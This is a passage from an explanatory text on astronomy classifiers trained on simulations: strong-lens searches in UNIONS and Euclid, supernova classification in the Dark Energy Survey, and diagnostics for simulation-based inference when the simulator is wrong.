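The rates in the table come from a network that Acevedo Barroso and colleagues built to search the Ultraviolet Near Infrared Optical Northern Survey (UNIONS) for lenses in which the nearer galaxy is an edge-on disc galaxy. They searched images of 3,600 square degrees of sky from the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope. Only about a hundred of the roughly 20,000 known lens candidates had a disc galaxy as the lens, so the team could not train on real examples.

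The search covered 6,978,977 sources, with no selection by colour. Before training anything, the team estimated how many lenses there were. They divided the sources into four ranges of brightness, drew 30,000 at random from each and inspected all 120,000 by eye. They graded anything interesting A (a clear lens), B (probably a lens, but needing more data) or C (lens-like features that something else could explain). From the results, they estimated that about 1 in 30,000 sources was an edge-on lens candidate.

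They then made 75,000 simulated lenses. For each one, they started from a real edge-on galaxy in the survey and modelled its mass as stars, distributed like its light, plus a halo of dark matter. They calculated how that mass would distort a Hubble Space Telescope image of another galaxy, blurred the result to match the survey and added it to the original image. Finally, they rejected images whose arcs were too faint or too blended with the galaxy to see. The Einstein radii were spread evenly between 1.2 and 2.6 arcseconds. For the non-lens class, they used 75,000 of the randomly inspected sources, which they knew contained no recognisable lenses.

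On a test set of 15,000 of these images, the network's area under the ROC curve was 0.9992, which means that, on average, a simulated lens ranked below 0.08 percent of the non-lenses. In a sample of seven million, that would be about 5,600 non-lenses.

The network gave 17,514 sources a score above 0.9, the team's threshold. At that threshold it had accepted 95 percent of the simulated lenses in the test set. Its false positive rate, adjusted to the survey's mix of bright and faint sources, was 0.0026. The expected purity follows from Bayes' rule:

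$$\frac{0.95 \times \frac{1}{30{,}000}}{0.95 \times \frac{1}{30{,}000} + 0.0026 \times \frac{29{,}999}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.012$$

Multiplying this by 17,514 gives about 211 edge-on lens candidates. Acevedo Barroso and colleagues give 208, and rounding in the published rates could explain the difference.

The inspectors found 63, which is 0.36 percent of the network's selection. Lenses of other kinds bring the total to 90, so more than 99 percent of the selected sources were still false. (The paper's abstract gives 61 instead of 63. It is probably counting only new discoveries, because two of the edge-on candidates had appeared in earlier searches.)

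Most of this low purity comes from rarity, as the team had predicted. The gap between simulated and real data could explain only the drop from 208 to 63.

### Why the prediction was too high

The search results provide a check on one of the three numbers used in the prediction, the false positive rate. A rate of 0.0026 implies about 18,100 false candidates among seven million sources, and the search produced about 17,450. The test set therefore gave a good estimate of how often the network would accept a non-lens, as expected, since the non-lenses in the test set were real images from the same survey.

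Acevedo Barroso and colleagues had also estimated the prevalence from real images, so they attribute most of the shortfall to completeness, the only one of the three quantities that they had measured on simulations. With a prevalence of 1 in 30,000, the sample would contain about 233 edge-on candidates. They found 63, which would be a completeness of 27 percent, compared with 95 percent on the test set. They conclude that the simulated test set led them to overestimate purity by at least a factor of two.

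Background noise was similar in the simulated lenses and the candidates, but the candidates were considerably brighter relative to the noise. Either the network had missed faint lenses, or the simulations had contained too many of them. The simulations also had an unrealistically even spread of Einstein radii.

The prevalence is less secure than this argument needs it to be. It rests on ten objects among the 120,000, one of them grade A or B and nine grade C. Each stands for a different number of sources, because the team inspected a much larger share of the bright ones:

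| Brightness range (magnitude) | Sources | Edge-on candidates among 30,000 inspected | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 18 (brightest) | 328,345 | 6 | 66 |
| 18 to 19 | 999,184 | 3 | 100 |
| 19 to 20 | 2,848,367 | 1 | 95 |
| 20 to 20.5 (faintest) | 2,802,381 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is about 260, or 1 in 27,000, and a single object accounts for 95 of it. If the inspectors had found no objects in that range, the estimate would have been 166, and if they had found two, it would have been 355. The standard error from counting alone is about 114. Within one standard error, the prediction for the network is roughly 140 to 355, or 2.2 to 5.6 times the 63 found, which fits the team's "at least a factor of two". But a rough 95 percent interval for the total is about 90 to 700, and at the low end the prediction would be only about a third too high.

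Completeness on real candidates can also be checked without knowing the prevalence. The team knew of 84 edge-on candidates, including those from the random inspection, early versions of the network and chance discoveries, and the final network had rejected 21 of them. If the network had missed only 5 percent of real candidates, those 21 would imply a total of about 420 in the survey. The network would then have selected about 400, and the inspectors would have overlooked five in six of these. That is implausible, so completeness was very probably below 95 percent, by an unknown amount.

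Poor simulations may not explain the whole gap. Two-thirds of the 63 candidates, and nine of the ten used to estimate the prevalence, are grade C, so other phenomena could explain them. The simulated lenses, by contrast, had all passed a visibility check. A network that accepts 95 percent of clear lenses and rejects many doubtful ones may be working as intended. Restricting the comparison to grades A and B would settle this, but the random inspection found only one edge-on object with either grade.

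### Measuring performance without simulated lenses

Acevedo Barroso and colleagues advise against relying on scores from simulated test sets. They propose two measures that use only real images. One is completeness relative to the random inspection, the number of candidates found divided by the number that the inspection implies. The other is the purity of the network's selection divided by the prevalence in the whole sample, which shows how much richer in lenses the selection is than a random draw of the same size. For edge-on lenses, the results were:

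| Grade | Magnitude | Found | Expected | Completeness | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17 to 18 | 4 | 11 | 36% | 231 times |
| C | 17 to 18 | 9 | 55 | 16% | 104 times |
| C | 18 to 19 | 21 | 100 | 21% | 56 times |
| C | 19 to 20 | 11 | 95 | 12% | 36 times |

Enrichment falls as galaxies get fainter, probably because faint arcs are harder to distinguish from the light of the galaxy in front. The first row is based on the only grade A or B object found in the random inspection. The 68 percent interval for the expected number is 8 to 35, which corresponds to a completeness of 11 to 50 percent. In the fainter ranges, the inspection found no edge-on objects of grade A or B, so it gives only an upper limit on how many exist. The network's selection contained 17 such objects with magnitudes between 18 and 20.

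These measures show how a network performs on real images, but they require 120,000 inspections and are available only after a search. The team suggests using them in rounds. A network trained on simulations selects the first candidates, people grade them, and the developers retrain the network on the real lenses found. The developers need to measure the prevalence only once.

### Lenses unlike the training examples

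The network was trained only on edge-on lenses. The team also found 65 candidates of other types, and the network had rejected 38 of them, including 12 of grade A. Judging by the random inspection, the survey contains about 720 grade A and B lenses of all types, and the network selected 46 of them.

Earlier searches had the opposite weakness. Most selected luminous red galaxies, which are massive and make the most obvious lenses, and placed their simulated arcs around the same kind of galaxy. A colour cut removes disc galaxies before a network receives them, and even without the cut, a network trained only on red galaxies tends to give other lenses low scores. Of the 84 edge-on candidates in UNIONS, 82 were missing from a database of known lenses, although several networks had already searched parts of the same sky. As with Rubin's variable stars, test scores do not reveal that these objects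 are being missed.

### Euclid's 2025 search

Euclid, a European space telescope launched in 2023, takes much sharper images than telescopes on the ground. Its first survey images covered 63 square degrees. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (Lines, Collett and colleagues, 2025) describes how five networks searched 1,086,554 galaxies in those images. Like the UNIONS team, the researchers trained on simulated lenses, but they evaluated their main network on real ones.

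That network was Zoobot, which its developers had already trained on 92 million volunteer classifications of galaxy shapes. Its early layers could recognise spiral arms, rings and mergers before it was trained on any lenses. Lines and colleagues retrained only the last few layers, hoping that keeping the early ones would stop the network from relying on quirks of the simulations, such as the orientation of the blur. Retraining three layers worked best. When they retrained four, the network recovered fewer lenses, probably because it lost some of what it had learned from real galaxies.

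To choose between versions of Zoobot, Lines and colleagues used 97 real Euclid lenses and 26,222 random images from elsewhere in the survey. People could closely inspect perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 images, so the researchers ranked all the images by score and counted how many lenses ranked high enough to be inspected. A team that can inspect only 10,000 images will miss a lens whether it ranks 10,001st or last. The area under the ROC curve, which the researchers didn't use, would still improve if that lens moved up from last to 10,001st.

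Experts graded 122 of Zoobot's 1,000 highest-ranked images as A (almost certain lenses), 41 as B, 67 as C and 770 as non-lenses. Grades A and B made up 16 percent of the images, a purity about twenty times that of the UNIONS network for its brightest galaxies.

Most of that difference comes from prevalence. Volunteers and experts also inspected 40,000 random Euclid images, and from these Lines and colleagues estimated that the whole sample contained about 780 grade A and B lenses, or 1 in 1,400. Zoobot's top 1,000 was therefore about 230 times richer in lenses than a random draw, and the figure for bright edge-on lenses in UNIONS was 231. The UNIONS value is too uncertain to call the two networks equally good, but recognisable lenses were about twenty times more common in the Euclid sample. Euclid's sharp images must account for part of this, because they separate arcs from the galaxies they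 would blur into in a ground-based image. The Euclid search also counted all types of lens, whereas the UNIONS figure covers only a rare type.

Validating on real lenses didn't make the purity forecast accurate either. Lines and colleagues expected a purity of about 20 percent when Zoobot had recovered 60 percent of lenses. In the search, its top 2,000 images contained 152 of the 250 grade A lenses found by all methods combined, or 61 percent, but the purity was only 7.6 percent. Counting grade B lenses would raise the purity somewhat. The forecast relied on a 2015 prediction of how common lenses are, so any error in that prediction directly affects the forecast purity.

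### Which training examples helped

Lines and colleagues had three sets of simulated lenses, all made by adding arcs to images of real galaxies. Two sets used luminous red galaxies whose masses were well known from their spectra. The known masses made the lensing more realistic, but the galaxies were so massive that easy-to-find lenses with large Einstein radii were over-represented. The third set used a wider range of galaxies, whose masses had to be estimated indirectly.

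Zoobot did best with one set of each kind. Adding more simulations often made it worse. Lines and colleagues take this as a sign that quality matters more than quantity for a network with so much prior training, which needs only about a thousand examples. This may not apply to networks trained from scratch. The second-best network, a small one with no prior training, used every available set plus 80 real lenses, and 69 of its top 1,000 images were grade A.

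Training data were not the only factor. All five networks used two of the simulated sets and many of the same labelled non-lenses, yet the number of grade A lenses in each network's top 1,000 ranged from 3 to 122.

The choice of negative examples also mattered. Random galaxies are representative, but few look like lenses, so a network can learn to reject them without learning the distinctions that matter near the top of the ranking. A smaller set of non-lenses, labelled by people, had a higher share of galaxies often mistaken for lenses, including about 2,300 spirals, 250 mergers and 60 ring galaxies, as well as red galaxies. Zoobot did better when trained with this set than with random galaxies or both combined. Most of its remaining false positives were chance alignments of unrelated galaxies, rather than the spirals that were a common problem for earlier lens finders.

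Zoobot had a milder form of the weakness seen in earlier searches. The Euclid images contained perhaps 20 to 30 edge-on lenses, a type missing from most simulations. Zoobot ranked these lower than typical lenses but still well above chance.

### Combining networks and volunteers

About 1,800 volunteers on the citizen-science project Space Warps also classified 115,329 of the Euclid images. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine E*, combined the volunteers' judgements with scores from eight networks.

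A score of 0.9 can mean very different things from different networks, so they first calibrated each one. On half of the data, they measured what fraction of images with a given score experts had graded A or B, and used that fraction as a probability. They then multiplied the evidence together. In odds form, their formula is

$$O = O_0 \prod_i \frac{O_i}{O_0}$$

where $O_0$ is the odds that a random image shows a lens, about 1 in 2,200 in their calibration data, and $O_i$ is the odds according to classifier $i$. Suppose two networks each give an image a 5 percent chance. Each has raised the odds by a factor of about 115, so together they raise them by about 13,000, and the probability becomes 86 percent. Two unimpressive scores can thus make a strong candidate, but only if the networks make their mistakes independently. Networks that shared training data agreed most closely, and the two best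 networks were also correlated, though less so on real lenses.

On the other half of the data, Holloway and colleagues compared purity at the threshold where each method finds half of the lenses:

| Method | Purity at 50% completeness |
|---|---|
| Volunteers (on random images) | 68% |
| All networks and volunteers combined | 52% |
| Zoobot | 7.3% |
| Second-best network | 2.1% |
| Other six networks | 0.07% to 0.36% |
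| Random choice | 0.05% |

The volunteers contributed most of the improvement. At a purity of 50 percent, the full combination found 52 percent of the lenses, while the best combination of networks alone found 25 percent. Averaging the raw scores worked much worse than calibrating them first. The "true" answers are expert grades, on which experts often disagree. The analysis also counts any lens that nobody inspected as a non-lens, which makes all the methods look slightly worse than they are.

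### Retraining on real lenses

*AstroVink* (2026) describes a network first trained on simulations, which did not cover the full variety of real lenses. Its developers therefore retrained it on 380 real candidates and 4,726 non-lenses from the 2025 Euclid search. An earlier network had wrongly flagged all of these non-lenses as lenses before people rejected them.

In *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, published in November 2026, Holloway, Verma and colleagues describe the Euclid team's search of about 2,000 square degrees, which followed much the same rounds that Acevedo Barroso and colleagues had proposed. Preliminary networks searched 200 square degrees, and experts graded the top-ranked images and found 1,245 candidates of grades A and B. Developers added these to the training data and retrained the networks, which then searched a separate 50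 square degrees. Volunteers and experts checked both high-scoring and random images from that area to measure how purity fell with rank. For the main search, the team went down each network's ranking until the expected purity dropped to 8 percent, a limit they chose to match the number of images that volunteers could inspect.

*Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines 2026) reports that the search began with 68 million objects and produced 15,072 candidates, 6,073 of them grade A and 8,999 grade B. Without volunteers, the networks could produce a list with 74 percent purity and an estimated 21 percent completeness. In 2025, Zoobot's top 1,000 had about the same estimated completeness but 16 percent purity. Retraining may not explain the whole improvement, because the two searches selected galaxies differently and the later one used several networks,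 but Holloway and colleagues credit retraining with much of the networks' performance.

Simulations are still needed for training even when real lenses are available. In *Enhancing deep-learning models*, Fogliardi, Holloway and colleagues (2026) took the best single network in the search, which had learned from simulated lenses first and real ones afterwards. They retrained it several times, changing one thing at a time, and compared the versions on a fixed test set. Without the simulated stage, average purity at high completeness fell by 84 percent for the version using only visible light and by 75 percent for the version that also used infrared images. The choice of non-lenses again had a substantial effect. Some of the altered versions scored higher than the final model on overall measures of classification, but the final model found more lenses at the threshold used in the search, so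 choosing the version with the best overall score would have meant missing some lenses.

If a network is retrained on its own discoveries, any type of lens it missed will also be missing from the new training data. To guard against this, the Euclid team kept simulated lenses in the training data and had volunteers inspect 50,000 random images regardless of score. In those images, the volunteers found only one probable lens that the networks had ranked too low for inspection. The team estimates that the main search found 73 percent of grade A lenses but only 34 percent of grades A and B combined. The search lost thousands of the missing lenses at a later stage, when volunteers graded the images and the team sent its experts only as many as they had time to check.

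## When classifier errors enter a scientific measurement

The searches described so far end with a list of candidates that people can check one at a time, but in other surveys the list is only an intermediate step. Cosmologists use thousands of supernovae to measure how the universe has expanded, and nobody will ever take a spectrum of most of them. The classifier's errors then matter only to the extent that they change the final measurement. In one well-studied case they changed it very little, even though the classifier was trained entirely on simulations.

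### How supernovae measure expansion

A Type Ia supernova is the explosion of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the sun. These explosions all reach nearly the same peak luminosity, so one that looks fainter is farther away. The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to Earth. If the universe has grown by a factor of $1+z$ since the explosion, so have the wavelengths, and $z$ is called the redshift. A plot of distance against redshift, the Hubble diagram, therefore shows how the universe expanded.

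Astronomers usually give the distance as a distance modulus, $\mu$, measured in magnitudes. The scale is logarithmic, with larger numbers for fainter objects, and an error of 0.1 magnitudes is an error of about 5 percent in distance. Type Ia supernovae are not quite identical, but the ones that fade slowly are more luminous and the redder ones are dimmer, so astronomers can correct for most of the variation:

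$$\mu = m + \alpha x_1 - \beta c - M$$

Here $m$ is the peak brightness as seen from Earth, $x_1$ measures how slowly the supernova fades, $c$ is its colour and $M$ is the true brightness of a standard explosion. The fit determines $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the data. The full formula has further terms for the host galaxy and selection effects.

The quantity cosmologists most want from the diagram is $w$, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the universe's expansion accelerate. Its density is proportional to $a^{-3(1+w)}$, where $a$ is the size of the universe, so it is constant if $w$ is exactly −1.

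Core-collapse supernovae, which are explosions of massive stars, vary widely in luminosity, and most are fainter than Type Ia supernovae. An analyst who mistakes a faint one for a Type Ia will overestimate its distance. Some peculiar kinds of Type Ia cause the same problem. Faint contaminants drop out of the sample at large distances, so the shift they cause in the average distance modulus varies with redshift. The fit would absorb a constant shift into $M$ without affecting $w$, but a shift that varies with redshift can look like a different value of $w$.

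The Dark Energy Survey (DES) found more than 20,000 candidate supernovae in five years. Its first cosmological analysis used 207 Type Ia supernovae confirmed by their spectra. For the full survey, Vincenzi, Brout and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, used 1,635 supernovae classified from their light curves alone, plus 194 nearby ones with spectra. A light curve records how bright a supernova was in each filter on each night. The redshifts of the 1,635 came from spectra of their host galaxies, which astronomers can take long after a supernova has faded.

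DES classified supernovae with SuperNNova, a recurrent neural network that reads a light curve one measurement at a time. It needs more than 100,000 training examples, but all the supernova surveys of the previous 15 years had confirmed only about 10,000 supernovae, most of them bright and nearby, according to an earlier paper in the same series, *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (Vincenzi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2021). So the team simulated the training examples. A program picks from a library of templates, each a model of how a supernova's spectrum changes over time, built from real observations. It gives the template a luminosity, a distance and a host galaxy, then calculates what the DES camera would have recorded on the nights it was observing. The main training set contained 287,000 simulated supernovae, half of them Type Ia.

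### Using probabilities instead of a cut

For each supernova, the network returns a probability $P$ that it is a Type Ia. The simplest way to use $P$ is a hard cut, which keeps every supernova with $P$ above 0.5 and treats it as a certain Type Ia. A supernova with a probability of 0.51 then counts as much as one with 0.99, and every contaminant that passes the cut enters the measurement at full weight.

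DES used a method called BEAMS (Bayesian Estimation Applied to Multiple Species) instead. It keeps both possibilities open for every supernova, whose likelihood is a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = P_i\,D_{\text{Ia}}(\mu_i) + (1-P_i)\,D_{\text{CC}}(\mu_i)$$

$D_{\text{Ia}}$ is a narrow bell curve around the distance modulus that a Type Ia should have at that redshift. $D_{\text{CC}}$ is the much broader distribution for contaminants, shifted towards fainter values. The fit multiplies the likelihoods of all the supernovae and finds the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the Hubble diagram that maximize the product. It starts from a reference cosmology and fits a free offset in each of 20 redshift bins, so that it doesn't assume the distances it is meant to measure.

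Each supernova then gets a new probability, which also takes its distance into account:

$$P_i' = \frac{P_i\,D_{\text{Ia}}}{P_i\,D_{\text{Ia}} + (1-P_i)\,D_{\text{CC}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives each of two supernovae a 0.9 probability of being Type Ia. Type Ia supernovae scatter around the expected magnitude by 0.15, and contaminants are on average 1 magnitude fainter, with a scatter of 0.6. If the first supernova has exactly the expected magnitude, its probability of being Type Ia rises to 0.993. If the second is 0.6 magnitudes fainter than expected, its probability falls to 0.015.

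Finally, the analysis divides each supernova's distance uncertainty by $\sqrt{P_i'}$, apart from a small rescaling. A measurement's weight in a fit is one over its uncertainty squared, so the weight is proportional to $P_i'$. The second supernova stays in the sample but has only 1.5 percent of the weight it would otherwise have.

The method needs approximately correct probabilities from the network and a specified $D_{\text{CC}}$, and the data do not directly supply either. DES took $D_{\text{CC}}$ from simulated core-collapse supernovae, so the analysis uses the templates twice, in training the classifier and in the fit.

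### Tests with different templates

In 2021, before the cosmological analysis, Vincenzi and colleagues tested what would happen if the templates were wrong. They trained versions of the network on three independent template libraries and tested each version on simulated surveys made with every library. They also simulated one survey with all core-collapse supernovae half a magnitude brighter and another with added dust, though the dust changed little. The table shows contamination, the percentage of accepted supernovae that are not Type Ia (100 percent minus the purity), at a threshold of 0.5.

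| Training data | Tested on main library | Main library, brighter | Jones library | DES library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main library | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Jones library | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| DES library | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Main library, absolute brightness kept | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Main library, random host galaxies | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Contamination ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 percent, and completeness on the main simulation ranged from 97.7 to 99.5 percent. Results from the network trained on the Jones library show why testing on the training simulator isn't enough. Its contamination was 1.0 percent on its own library and 1.7 percent on the main one, although the two simulated surveys had similar shares of contaminants before classification. The main library has more varied core-collapse supernovae, and the network trained on it generalized better to the other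 two libraries.

The last two rows are deliberate variations. A network given absolute brightnesses learned to classify faint supernovae as core-collapse, and it rejected 10 to 15 percent of the Type Ia supernovae that were unusually faint for their redshift. Assigning host galaxies at random made the simulated hosts too dim on average, and the network trained on them rejected a significant share of real Type Ia supernovae in bright, massive galaxies. The placement of injected sources affected the KMTNet classifier in a similar way.

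All these purities are far higher than any in the lens searches, but by Bayes' rule this is due to the starting odds rather than a better classifier. Ordinary checks on the shape and colour of the light curve have already removed most other supernovae before the network is applied. Only about 8 percent of the remaining candidates are contaminants, which gives odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of a Type Ia, whereas lenses are rare. Rejecting about nine in ten of these contaminants is enough to reduce contamination from 8 percent to 0.8 percent. The network's false positive rate is therefore around 10 percent, nearly forty times that of the UNIONS lens finder.

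The team then measured how these errors affected $w$. For each simulated survey, they compared the value fitted to the contaminated sample with the value from a perfectly classified one, and averaged the difference over 50 random versions of the survey. In the preferred setup, the bias was between 0.002 and 0.008, depending on the templates. They estimated the systematic error from contamination at 0.004 or less, while the expected statistical error was 0.039. Adding 0.004 in quadrature raises the total uncertainty by only half a percent.

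The abstract's figure for the systematic error, "at most 0.004", applies when the fit models the contaminants with simulations. When the fit used an adjustable polynomial instead, the error was 0.007. The team considers the simulation-based model more reliable. Both figures also depend on an outside measurement of how much matter the universe contains. Contamination mostly shifts the result along a direction in which supernovae alone can't separate the amount of matter from $w$, and the outside measurement prevents that shift.

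The neural network helps limit the bias, but much of the protection comes from contaminants usually having the wrong distance. With no classifier, and every supernova that passed the light-curve checks treated as a Type Ia, the bias reached −0.082 in the worst simulation, twice the statistical error. Discarding supernovae more than about four standard deviations from the Hubble diagram cut the worst case to −0.030. On the real data, this crude method and the full one gave values of $w$ that differed by only 0.0018.

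### The 2024 analysis

For the real measurement, Vincenzi and colleagues varied both the templates and the classifier. They trained SuperNNova on each of the three libraries. They also trained two other classifiers on the main library: SCONE, which also uses machine learning, and SNIRF, which uses a random forest (a method that combines the votes of many decision trees).

The classifiers often disagreed about individual supernovae. All three gave the same class to 90 percent of the sample, and the three versions of SuperNNova agreed on 94.2 percent. But the effect on $w$ was small. These are the shifts relative to the standard analysis, using supernovae only, where the statistical error is 0.132:

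| Change | Shift in $w$ |
|---|---|
| SuperNNova trained on the Jones library | −0.005 |
| SuperNNova trained on the DES library | +0.015 |
| SNIRF instead of SuperNNova | +0.029 |
| Polynomial model of contaminants | +0.002 |
| Hard cut at 0.5 instead of BEAMS | −0.033 |

Even the hard cut moved the result by only a quarter of the statistical error, and a shift of that size was typical in simulated surveys. With a sample this pure, BEAMS only refines the result. Contamination accounted for less than a tenth of the total systematic uncertainty, much less than calibration or the unexplained variation among Type Ia supernovae.

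Selection effects were a much larger potential source of error than misclassification. Near the survey's limit, the camera finds only the brighter supernovae, so the average distance comes out too short. The analysis uses simulations to correct for this, by about 0.1 magnitudes at high redshift. Leaving out both BEAMS and these corrections changed $w$ by −1.02. The hard cut, which kept the corrections, changed it by only −0.033, so nearly all of the larger shift probably came from supernovae the survey had missed rather than from misclassification.

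The team also tested the classifiers on real data from DES, using 207 Type Ia supernovae and 43 others that had spectra. The standard version of SuperNNova recognised 203 of the 207 and misclassified 2 of the 43 others as Type Ia. The version trained on the Jones library misclassified 6 of the 43, and SNIRF recognised only 192 of the 207. With only 43 supernovae of other types, the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard version's false positive rate is wide, from 1 to 15 percent. Supernovae with spectra are also brighter than most of the sample.

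The other check covers the whole sample and uses the fit's estimate of how much of the likelihood belongs to contaminants. That share was 6.5 percent in the real data and 6.6 ± 0.8 percent in 25 simulated surveys. The true value in the simulations was 5.3 percent, so the estimate runs slightly high, but the agreement between the real and simulated estimates means the simulations contained about the right amount of contamination. The UNIONS lens search had no such agreement between prediction and result.

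### What the result assumes about the templates

Training on simulations worked here, assuming that the core-collapse supernovae in the templates resemble the distant ones in the survey. Vincenzi, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* that most measurements of how common and how luminous core-collapse supernovae are come from small, nearby samples, at redshifts below about 0.05. The Dark Energy Survey (DES) reaches a redshift of 1.2, when the universe was less than half its present size. Simulations of an earlier survey, Pan-STARRS, could reproduce its contaminants only if core-collapse supernovae were made one magnitude brighter than the published measurements. The DES simulations matched the data without this adjustment. Across different assumptions, they predicted between 5.8 and 9.3 percent contamination before classification.

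Varying the library tests this assumption only in part. If distant galaxies produce a kind of supernova that is missing from all three libraries, switching libraries will not reveal it. An unknown kind with the wrong luminosity would still show up as extra outliers on the Hubble diagram. In 2021 the team saw a few outliers of more than a magnitude that were absent from the simulations, and suspected that the software had matched those supernovae to the wrong galaxies. A contaminant with nearly the right luminosity would not stand out. One such supernova has little effect on $w$, but a population whose luminosity drifts with redshift could bias it.

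This will matter more for Rubin, whose survey should provide at least 25 times as many usable Type Ia supernovae as DES. If the statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would fall from 0.039 to about 0.008, and a systematic error of 0.004 to 0.007 would no longer be negligible.

### When a network estimates the parameters directly

In the DES analysis, the network only labels supernovae, and an explicit statistical model turns the labels and distances into a value for $w$. Simulation-based inference uses a network for the whole task. It is useful when nobody can write down the probability of the data given the parameters, but a program can simulate data for any parameters.

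Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, describes the most common version, neural posterior estimation. A researcher draws parameters $\theta$ from a prior, the range of values considered plausible beforehand, and runs the simulator to get data $x$. Many repetitions give a training set of pairs. The network takes $x$ and returns a probability distribution $q(\theta\,|\,x)$ over the parameters. Training minimises

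$$-\sum_i \log q(\theta_i\,|\,x_i)$$

which rewards the network for putting high probability on the parameters that actually produced each simulated dataset. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, the minimum is exactly the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. The researcher then feeds in the real observation and reads off the answer.

That posterior is correct for simulated data, but it is correct for real data only if the simulator is accurate. Suppose a toy simulator draws $\theta$ between 0 and 10 and returns a measurement equal to $\theta$ plus noise of 0.1, but the real instrument also adds an unknown constant of 0.5. If the true value is 4, the measurement will be close to 4.5, and a perfectly trained network will report about 4.5 ± 0.1, which is wrong by five standard deviations. Averaging a hundred measurements makes this worse, because the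 reported uncertainty shrinks to 0.01 while the error stays at about 0.5.

A different failure occurs when the real data look unlike anything in the training set. The training loss does not constrain the network's output on such data. The output is still a probability distribution that adds up to one, so the network cannot return "none of these", and the distribution may be narrow and centered on the wrong values.

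The usual quality checks can't detect either failure. Calibration tests compare the network's distributions with the true parameters of held-out simulations and check, for example, that 68 percent intervals contain the true value 68 percent of the time. As Thiele notes, these tests find poorly trained networks, but they don't use the real observation, so they can't reveal a wrong simulator. The network in the toy example would pass all of them.

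### Three ways to look for a wrong simulator

*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where the problem had already surfaced. The data are the positions of more than 100,000 galaxies from the BOSS survey. Two of the parameters are $\Omega_m$, matter's share of the universe's total energy, and $\sigma_8$, a measure of how clumpy that matter is. The simulator follows dark matter as it collapses under gravity, identifies the dense clumps (halos), places galaxies in them and imitates the survey's gaps and blind spots. A program then condenses each map of galaxies into 3,677 numbers that describe clustering at different scales. The training set had 20,000 simulated maps.

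**Testing on a different simulator.** The network learns from one simulator, and researchers test it on data from another, where they still know the true parameters. For each test map they calculate

$$\frac{\text{estimate} - \text{true value}}{\text{stated uncertainty}}$$

and check that the spread of these values is the same for every simulator. The galaxy team had 500 maps from the original simulator, 500 from one with a different method of finding halos and a simpler way of placing galaxies, and 1,000 from one with a different simulation of gravity as well as another halo finder. The original network gave biased values of $\sigma_8$ on both alternatives.

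This test can reveal only errors that the simulators don't share. In the toy example, a second simulator would expose the problem only if its programmers had included the constant 0.5. The DES tests with three template libraries have the same limit. The test also doesn't use the real observation, which may differ from all the simulators.

**Disagreement among networks.** If several networks learn from the same simulations and perform equally well on held-out ones, they should give similar answers for any data that resemble the training set. Far from the training set, nothing forces them to agree. The standard measure of how much two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

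$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,q_j) = \int q_i(\theta)\,\log\frac{q_i(\theta)}{q_j(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical. For two bell curves of equal width $\sigma$ whose centres are a distance $d$ apart, it equals $d^2/2\sigma^2$, so a gap of one standard deviation gives 0.5 and a gap of three gives 4.5. The divergence from $q_i$ to $q_j$ generally differs from the one in the other direction, so Pierre and colleagues average over all ordered pairs of $N$ networks:

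$$D_v = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} D_{\text{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,q_j)$$

One check compares the result with its typical value on held-out simulations. On the BOSS data, networks with different architectures but similar scores gave clearly different values of $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$, which suggests that the real map lay outside the range of the simulated maps.

Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, propose the same kind of test with networks trained under identical conditions. The integral is easy to estimate by drawing samples from one network's distribution and averaging the difference between the two log-probabilities. They interpret the divergence as a lower bound on the error, since two answers that contradict each other can't both be close to the truth. A large value may come from a wrong simulator, too few simulations or unfinished training,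 and the test doesn't identify which. A small value is even less informative, because all the networks may have converged on the same wrong answer, as in the toy example, where every well-trained network gives 4.5.

**Posterior predictive checks.** The researcher draws parameters from the network's estimated posterior, runs the simulator with them and compares the simulated data with the real data. If the posterior is right, the real data should look like a typical simulation. Unlike the calibration tests, this check uses the real observation, and it can expose both a badly trained network and a wrong simulator. Thiele warns that it takes a lot of computation, because it requires new simulations, and that with complex data researchers have to choose which features to compare.

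The check can't detect an error that a wrong parameter value compensates for. For example, the toy simulator reproduces the real measurement perfectly when run with $\theta = 4.5$. Such compensation is easier in a simulator with many adjustable settings, and the one for BOSS has nine just for placing galaxies in halos. The choice of features also matters, because a point can lie far outside a cloud of simulated points and still look ordinary along each axis separately.

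The network comparison and the predictive check therefore both miss the toy error, and the simulator test detects it only if someone has already thought of that error. An independent measurement of a known quantity would catch it.

### What the galaxy-clustering study found

Pierre and colleagues used the first two diagnostics to decide what to repair. They compared each of the 3,677 numbers between the original simulator and the first alternative, and found differences of up to 12 standard deviations. They discarded every number that differed by more than one standard deviation, which removed just under half, mostly those describing small scales. They also trained the networks with an added penalty that pulls the real observation towards the simulated ones, a form of domain adaptation.

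Both steps were necessary. Discarding numbers alone made the results much more consistent between simulators, but the networks still disagreed about the real data. With the penalty alone, the networks agreed about the real data but remained biased on other simulators. With both steps, the estimates of $\sigma_8$ were consistent across all three simulators, including the second alternative, which the team had not used to choose what to discard. The corrected results for BOSS were $\Omega_m = 0.32 \pm 0.02$ and $\sigma_8 = 0.80 \pm 0.02$, which are 1.4 and 3.1 times more precise, respectively, than those from a standard analysis. They were also slightly more precise than the uncorrected results, despite using half the numbers, because disagreement among the ten networks no longer widened the combined uncertainty.

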